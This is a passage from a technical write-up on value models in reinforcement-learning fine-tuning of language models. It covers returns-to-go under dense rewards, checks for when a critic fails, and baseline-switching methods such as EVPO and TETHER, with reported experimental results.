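For the rubric task, a frozen 4-billion-parameter model graded each response against a list of criteria written for that prompt. Showing the value model the same rubric increased its explained variance but didn't improve the policy. Qi and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple for the extra accuracy to matter.

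The comparison with Dr. GRPO is less controlled than the comparison between value models, because BPCO covered 16 times as many prompts per iteration and matching the number of responses leaves out the compute used to train the value model. Qi and colleagues report learning curves but not the number of seeds, so small differences between the curves may be due to chance.

### What changes under dense rewards

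All these recipes used one reward per response, with no KL penalty in the reward. None of these experiments tested them with dense rewards, but the necessary changes follow from the definitions.

When rewards arrive at each sentence or token, the value model's target at each token becomes the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards still to come. Using the total for the whole response would train the model to predict rewards that have already arrived. Pretraining should also use returns-to-go, which requires running the sentence or token scorer on every pretraining response.

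The output range has to cover the sum of the remaining rewards, and the type of reward determines how wide that is. With the toxicity differences described earlier, the return-to-go is the current toxicity score minus the final one. A bounded head can predict the final score, $\hat\tau_n$, between 0 and 1, and the trainer can then compute

$$V = \tau_{j-1}-\hat\tau_n .$$

The classifier's score for the finished sentences, $\tau_{j-1}$, is also a valid input for the value model, because it depends only on text the policy has already written. The score for the current sentence is not valid until that sentence ends.

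Additive penalties are harder to bound. With a final score between 0 and 1, a limit of 400 tokens and a penalty of 0.25 per flagged token, returns can range from −100 to 1. An arctangent head scaled to this range and initialized at its midpoint would start by predicting −49.5 everywhere, although typical returns may be close to 0. A better design gives the penalties their own head, starts it at the average penalty observed in pretraining, and keeps the bounded head for the final score.

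A KL penalty in the reward causes a different problem by changing the value model's target even if the final scores stay the same. During pretraining, the policy is usually identical to the reference model, so every log ratio is zero and the value model learns nothing about the penalty. Once the policy has drifted as far as in the earlier 200-token example, the expected return at the first token is 0.5 lower. If the value model hasn't fully adjusted, its predictions are too high, and at λ = 1 the advantages are too low by the same amount.

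The KL penalty also has no fixed lower bound, so the reward range no longer limits the return. The simplest solution is to keep the penalty out of the value model's target. The trainer can put it in the policy's loss, as GRPO does, or give it a separate baseline that averages the remaining penalty at each token position and updates with every batch. The value model then predicts only the scores, whose range stays fixed as the policy drifts.

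## Checking the value model during training and falling back when it fails

A value model can predict well early in a run and fail later because the policy whose rewards it predicts keeps changing. The damage appears late in the reward curve, and several unrelated faults can produce the same curve. Each sign in the table has an easy check that helps distinguish a bad value model from other causes.

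| Sign | Check | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance at or below zero | Compute it within prompts, against observed returns, before the value model trains on the batch | Give the policy a group baseline while the value model keeps training |
| Predictions outside the reward range | Count them in every batch | Bound the value head, or use a classification loss for rewards of 0 and 1 |
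| Errors that vary with token position | Average the prediction minus the return at fixed token counts | Use observed returns as targets, pretrain longer, and keep truncated responses in value training |
| Growing policy gradients | Compare the mean squared advantage from the predictions with that from a group baseline on the same batch | If the predictions give the larger number, stop using them. Otherwise check the reward scale and the policy's probability ratios |
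| Reward that rises and then collapses | Restart from an earlier checkpoint with λ = 1, and again with a group baseline | Depends on which restart survives |

### What the usual numbers can miss

Explained variance looks too high if the trainer computes it against bootstrapped targets or over a mixed batch. An off-by-one error can also raise it. A token's baseline must be the value prediction from the position before that token. If the code reads the prediction one position later, the baseline depends on the token itself and cancels part of the token's credit. To catch this error, a trainer can replace one token in a stored response and check that the baseline for that position stays the same.

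A value model that serves only as a baseline helps when its explained variance is above zero. A method that uses differences between predictions needs more accurate predictions. Suppose a step raises the true chance of success from 0.50 to 0.55, and the predictions before and after it have independent errors of about 0.10. The difference between them then has a typical error of 0.14, almost three times the real change.

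*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) tracks explained variance for a method of this kind, CARL, which credits each segment of a tool-using response with the change in predicted value. After pretraining, explained variance on held-out responses was 0.52 with a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.48 with a 3-billion-parameter one. It passed 0.60 at about step 100 for the larger model and step 150 for the smaller, which is also when CARL overtook ordinary PPO. Two models are too few to establish 0.60 as a general threshold, but the results suggest that explained variance just above zero is too low for heavy bootstrapping.

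The value loss is a worse guide. *DVPO* (2025), which is unrelated to the frozen-value method of the same name, examines a version of PPO that makes several value predictions and keeps the lowest. The value loss in this version was stable, but the predictions clustered near their lower bound. Plotting the spread of the predictions would show this.

Predictions can also become flat within each response. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li and colleagues trace part of this to the loss. With one final reward $R$ as the target at every token, and $\bar v$ for the average prediction over the response,

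$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-\bar v)^2 .$$

The last term penalizes every change in the prediction during the response, including correct ones. This would do no harm with unlimited data, because squared error is still lowest when each prediction equals the expected reward from that point. With limited data, the model can easily lower the loss by learning one number per response. Neighbouring positions differ by only one token, so they add little new information. Training on a sample of positions might therefore help, since it leaves most predictions out of the penalty.

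### Errors by position and by prompt

To check errors by position, the trainer should group predictions by the number of tokens written so far rather than by the fraction of the response completed. The fraction depends on the final length, which is unknown when the value model makes its prediction. If correct solutions tend to be short, tokens in the last tenth of a response will belong to correct solutions more often than could be predicted from the text so far. Even a perfect value model's predictions would then look too low there.

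Some trainers leave responses that hit the length limit out of the policy update. Leaving them out of value model training too can make the value model overestimate the reward late in a response. Suppose half of the responses that reach 7,000 tokens are cut off and score 0, and the other half succeed 60% of the time. The expected reward at that point is 0.3, but a value model trained only on finished responses learns to predict 0.6. *EasyPPO* (2026) therefore removes truncated responses from policy training but still trains the value model on them.

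*EasyPPO* also reports that prompts with very noisy returns can dominate the value model's updates. If returns have a standard deviation of 10 on one prompt and 1 on another, the first prompt contributes about 100 times as much variance to the gradient. EasyPPO divides each prompt's value loss by the standard deviation of its sampled returns, which evens out the noise across prompts. Anyone who copies this needs a minimum divisor for prompts whose returns are all equal.

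EasyPPO's third change is to use moderately smaller mini-batches for the value model. Gradient clipping shrinks a mini-batch's whole gradient when it is too large, so one outlier weakens the contribution of every response in the same mini-batch. Splitting a mini-batch of 512 responses into mini-batches of 64 reduces the number of other responses an outlier affects from 511 to 63.

With all three changes, EasyPPO's best validation scores were higher than PPO's by 14.9% on coding problems with continuous rewards, 2.3% on AIME 2024 and 9.5% on multi-turn search. These are relative gains, so the improvement in mathematics was small.

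### Finding the cause of a collapse

When reward rises and then collapses, the clearest way to check whether the value model is responsible is to start three new runs from a checkpoint saved before the decline. The first keeps the original settings to show whether the collapse happens again. The second sets λ to 1 in the policy's advantage estimates, and the third replaces the value model's predictions with a group baseline.

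If only the run with the original settings fails, errors in later predictions were probably biasing the update. If the run with λ = 1 also fails but the group baseline works, the predictions are too noisy even as a baseline. If all three runs collapse, the value model is probably not the cause, and it makes more sense to check the policy's clipping rule, stale responses and the reward. Qi and colleagues' default PPO run, described earlier, collapsed at λ = 1 and recovered when they changed the limit on policy updates. If training reward keeps rising while independent judges prefer the responses less, the problem is a different one and probably lies in the reward model.

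Pan and colleagues ran a similar test at the start of training, using a 3-billion-parameter model and two small grid games: Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target, and FrozenLake, where the player crosses slippery ice while avoiding holes. For about the first 150 steps on Sokoban, the value model's explained variance stayed near or below zero, gradients were large, and the success rate was low and unstable. Using the average return as the baseline for the first 50 steps on Sokoban, or the first 25 on FrozenLake, made learning faster and steadier. Training the value model alone for 200 steps before training the policy also helped. These results suggest that the value model's poor predictions were slowing the policy's learning.

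### Comparing predictions with sampled continuations

All of these checks use one observed reward per response. A more direct test estimates the true value of a partial response by having the policy finish it many times. The VinePPO paper, first released in 2024 and published at ICML in 2025, used this test.

The trainer cuts some responses between reasoning steps and, as in the earlier pilot, estimates the success rate $\hat p_j$ at each cut from $n$ continuations. With rewards of 0 and 1, the value model's mean squared error is about

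$$\operatorname{mean}_j\big[(\hat V_j-\hat p_j)^2\big]-\operatorname{mean}_j\!\left[\frac{\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)}{n-1}\right],$$

where the second term removes the sampling noise. With 200 cuts and 16 continuations of half a response each, the test takes as much generation as 1,600 full responses, or about three training steps at 512 responses a step.

A second test checks whether the value model can rank alternatives. The policy generates several possible next steps from the same point, and the trainer samples continuations from each. The value model passes if it predicts the highest value for the step whose continuations succeed most often. This ability matters most when λ is low, because training then depends on differences between predictions.

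The ranking test needs more continuations than the first test, and with too few, even a perfect value model looks unreliable. If one step leads to success 50% of the time and another 70%, eight continuations from each will rank them in the wrong order about one time in five, counting half of the ties as errors. With 64 from each, that happens about one time in 100.

*VinePPO* found that PPO's value models often misjudged partial solutions to math problems and ranked next steps barely better than chance. *Bringing Value Models Back* later found a similar result for an ordinary value model in the ranking test described earlier. The VinePPO tests predate the pretraining and target changes in VC-PPO and VAPO, so they show how badly an ordinary recipe can fail but don't measure the best a value model can do.

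VinePPO then trains on the sampled averages instead of a value model's predictions. The averages are noisy, but they don't introduce the bias that wrong predictions do. VinePPO reached a higher peak accuracy than PPO in fewer updates and less total time, although each update was slower. It also had higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy, so the policy learned more from each problem it fitted, which is valuable when problems are scarce.

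For most teams, sampled values are more practical as an occasional check than as a permanent replacement for the value model, because sampling takes so much compute. Suppose a trainer estimates values at 10 points in each response, with eight continuations per point. If the continuations average half a response each, every training response requires generating another 40 responses' worth of text. By the earlier operation counts, with a verifier and no KL penalty, this adds $80N$ operations per token to the usual $10N$. The total of $90N$ is five times PPO's $18N$ and close to the count given earlier for VinePPO.

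### EVPO: switching to the group mean

EVPO keeps a value model but ignores its predictions when they seem to add noise. Pan and colleagues start from a comparison of two variances. Let $\sigma_V^2$ be the variance of the true values that the baseline should track, $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the value model's errors, and $\sigma_u^2$ the part of the reward that is still unpredictable. If the errors are independent of that unpredictable part,

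$$\text{EV}=\frac{\sigma_V^2-\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_u^2}.$$

The denominator is positive, so the sign depends only on whether $\sigma_V^2$ exceeds $\sigma_e^2$, which is the earlier break-even rule. When a prompt's score is zero or negative, EVPO replaces the value model's predictions for that prompt with the group mean. EVPO trains the value model whether or not it uses the model's predictions, and the policy always uses λ = 1.

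The formula uses one prediction from each response, so the score depends on which token position the prediction comes from. At the first token, the prediction is the same for every response to a prompt, so the score is exactly zero and the rule always selects the group mean. The trainer therefore needs to use a later position, or several.

To test whether bad predictions cause harm, Pan and colleagues trained PPO on FrozenLake until it stopped improving, then continued for another 150 steps with random noise added to every value prediction. Predictions averaged about 0.5 in size, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, 1, 3 or 10. The success rate fell as the noise increased and collapsed completely at 10. With rewards of 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowers explained variance to −3 or below.

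The main experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model on three agent tasks and a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems, which the paper calls MATH. StarPO-S is a version of PPO that filters out responses from prompts whose rewards vary little. The table shows each method's best validation success rate.

| Task | Starting model | PPO | StarPO-S | GRPO | DAPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
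| Sokoban | 0.139 | 0.314 | 0.455 | 0.156 | 0.162 | 0.604 |
| FrozenLake | 0.133 | 0.611 | 0.359 | 0.234 | 0.207 | 0.684 |
| WebShop | 0.025 | 0.252 | 0.178 | 0.143 | 0.127 | 0.303 |
| MATH | 0.332 | 0.373 | 0.371 | 0.379 | 0.385 | 0.416 |

EVPO came first on every task, and its lead was by far the largest on Sokoban. Its lead of about 3 points over DAPO in mathematics is weak evidence because each score comes from only 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each. Pan and colleagues chose learning rates based on how much PPO improved on the starting model, then used the same rates for GRPO. On Sokoban, they trained EVPO and PPO for 500 steps and GRPO for 400. The comparison with PPO is therefore fairer than the one with GRPO.

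On three of the tasks, EVPO used the group mean often at first and less as the value model improved. On FrozenLake, it started using the group mean more often again around step 80, when the policy stopped improving. A single switch from one baseline to the other would not have allowed for this change.

Pan and colleagues also tried thresholds from −0.2 to 0.2 and found that zero worked best. Higher thresholds led to a late collapse because the policy made too little use of good predictions, and lower ones slowed early training. With the earlier correction for sampling error, the break-even point is about −0.14 for groups of eight. Zero may have worked better because the value models also misjudged each prompt's average reward, an error this score doesn't measure.

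EVPO can therefore keep a bad baseline. If the policy solves a prompt half the time and the value model predicts around 0.9 for every response, the error adds 0.16 to the mean squared advantage. The score can still be positive if the predictions rank the responses slightly better than chance.

Small groups also make the switch unreliable. Suppose the predictions within a group vary randomly by 0.1 and the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5. The true score is then below zero, but a group of eight responses gives a positive score about 40% of the time. With 128 responses to the prompt, that falls to about 13%. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem applies to the true explained variance and does not guarantee anything about a score computed from a finite batch.

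EVPO also chooses the baseline using the rewards of the responses it is about to train on. The choice can therefore depend on the current token, which violates the condition for a valid baseline and slightly biases the update. Using scores from earlier batches would avoid this bias. EVPO must still store and train the value model even when it uses the group mean for every prompt.

### TETHER: mixing the two baselines

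Venkatraman and colleagues propose a gradual alternative in *Le Critique*. TETHER takes a weighted average of the leave-one-out mean $b_i$ and the value model's prediction:

$$b_{i,t}^{\text{TETHER}}=(1-\rho)\,b_i+\rho V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_{i,t}=R_i-b_{i,t}^{\text{TETHER}} .$$

The weight $\rho$ starts at 0, so training begins with the group baseline. After each batch, the trainer finds the weight that would have predicted the observed rewards with the lowest squared error. This is an ordinary least-squares fit with one unknown:

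$$\hat\rho=\frac{\sum_{i,t}(R_i-b_i)(V(s_t)-b_i)}{\sum_{i,t}(V(s_t)-b_i)^2}.$$

The numerator is positive if moving from the group mean towards the predictions also moves towards the rewards. In theory, mixing the two baselines with the best weight between 0 and 1 predicts rewards at least as well as either baseline alone. Because one batch gives a noisy estimate, TETHER updates the weight slowly, with $\rho_k=0.95\rho_{k-1}+0.05\hat\rho_k$. It applies the new weight only to the next batch, so no response's reward influences its own baseline.

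The earlier worked example shows how much mixing the two baselines can help. Halfway through a response, 0.100 of the variance was unpredictable, and a group baseline from four samples left 0.213. The next table assumes that the two baselines' errors are independent.

| Value model's squared error | Left by value model | Left by better of the two | Best weight ρ | Left by mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
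| 0.020 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.85 | 0.117 |
| 0.040 | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.74 | 0.130 |
| 0.113 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.50 | 0.157 |
| 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.213 | 0.36 | 0.172 |

Mixing the value model with the group mean helps most when the two baselines are about equally good, but a value model that is worse than the group mean can still help. The gain shrinks if their errors are similar. A value model with flat predictions has nearly the same errors as the group mean, because neither changes with the text generated so far.

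Venkatraman and colleagues tested TETHER on the three tasks from their experiments with hidden information (Reasoning Gym, CodeIO and Sudoku) and on MiniF2F, where the policy writes formal mathematical proofs and gets up to three attempts with compiler feedback. Groups had eight responses in Reasoning Gym and four in the other tasks. These results are training rewards averaged over two seeds in Reasoning Gym and three in the other tasks.

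| Task | TETHER against value model alone | TETHER against group mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | Better | Better |
| CodeIO | Better | About equal |
| Sudoku | Better | Worse |
| MiniF2F | Better | Better |

The fitted weights usually stayed well between 0 and 1, so both baselines contributed. The weight on the value model ended up largest on Sudoku, although the value model alone did worst there. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that bad early predictions had held back the policy trained on the value model alone, and that the damage built up. But TETHER started from the group mean and still finished below the group mean alone. The weights are fitted only to predict rewards and don't account for some tokens having much larger gradients than others, so the best predictor isn't always the best baseline.

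A single weight also treats all token positions alike. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest fitting separate weights for early and late tokens, but they haven't tested this. Separate weights should suit tasks like Sudoku, where a nearly full grid is much easier to judge than an empty one.

### Switching or mixing

No experiment compares EVPO with TETHER on the same task, so the choice depends on how each one fails. TETHER is the better default for a trainer who already samples groups of responses. It uses the information in a mediocre value model, its fit accounts for errors in the average prediction, and it does not use a response's own reward to choose that response's baseline.

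If the value model becomes useless between one batch and the next, TETHER's smoothed weight takes about 14 steps to fall by half, while EVPO can react at once. Venkatraman and colleagues also expect switching to work better when batches are too small to estimate a weight reliably, or when one baseline is clearly superior. A trainer can combine the methods by using TETHER's weight by default and setting it to zero when explained variance over the last few batches is far below zero.

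Both methods need several responses per prompt. With only one, the fallback is the average reward of the batch. Explained variance over the mixed batch is then the right measure for deciding when to switch, because it also compares the value model with a single number for all prompts.

The group mean is a weaker fallback on long tasks, where Wei and colleagues found that GRPO needs larger batches to match PPO. Pan and colleagues caution that explained variance may behave differently with dense rewards or a learned reward model, settings they didn't test. For sentence-level toxicity penalties, either method would have to replace the final reward with the return-to-go, and the group mean with the average return-to-go of the other responses at the same sentence.
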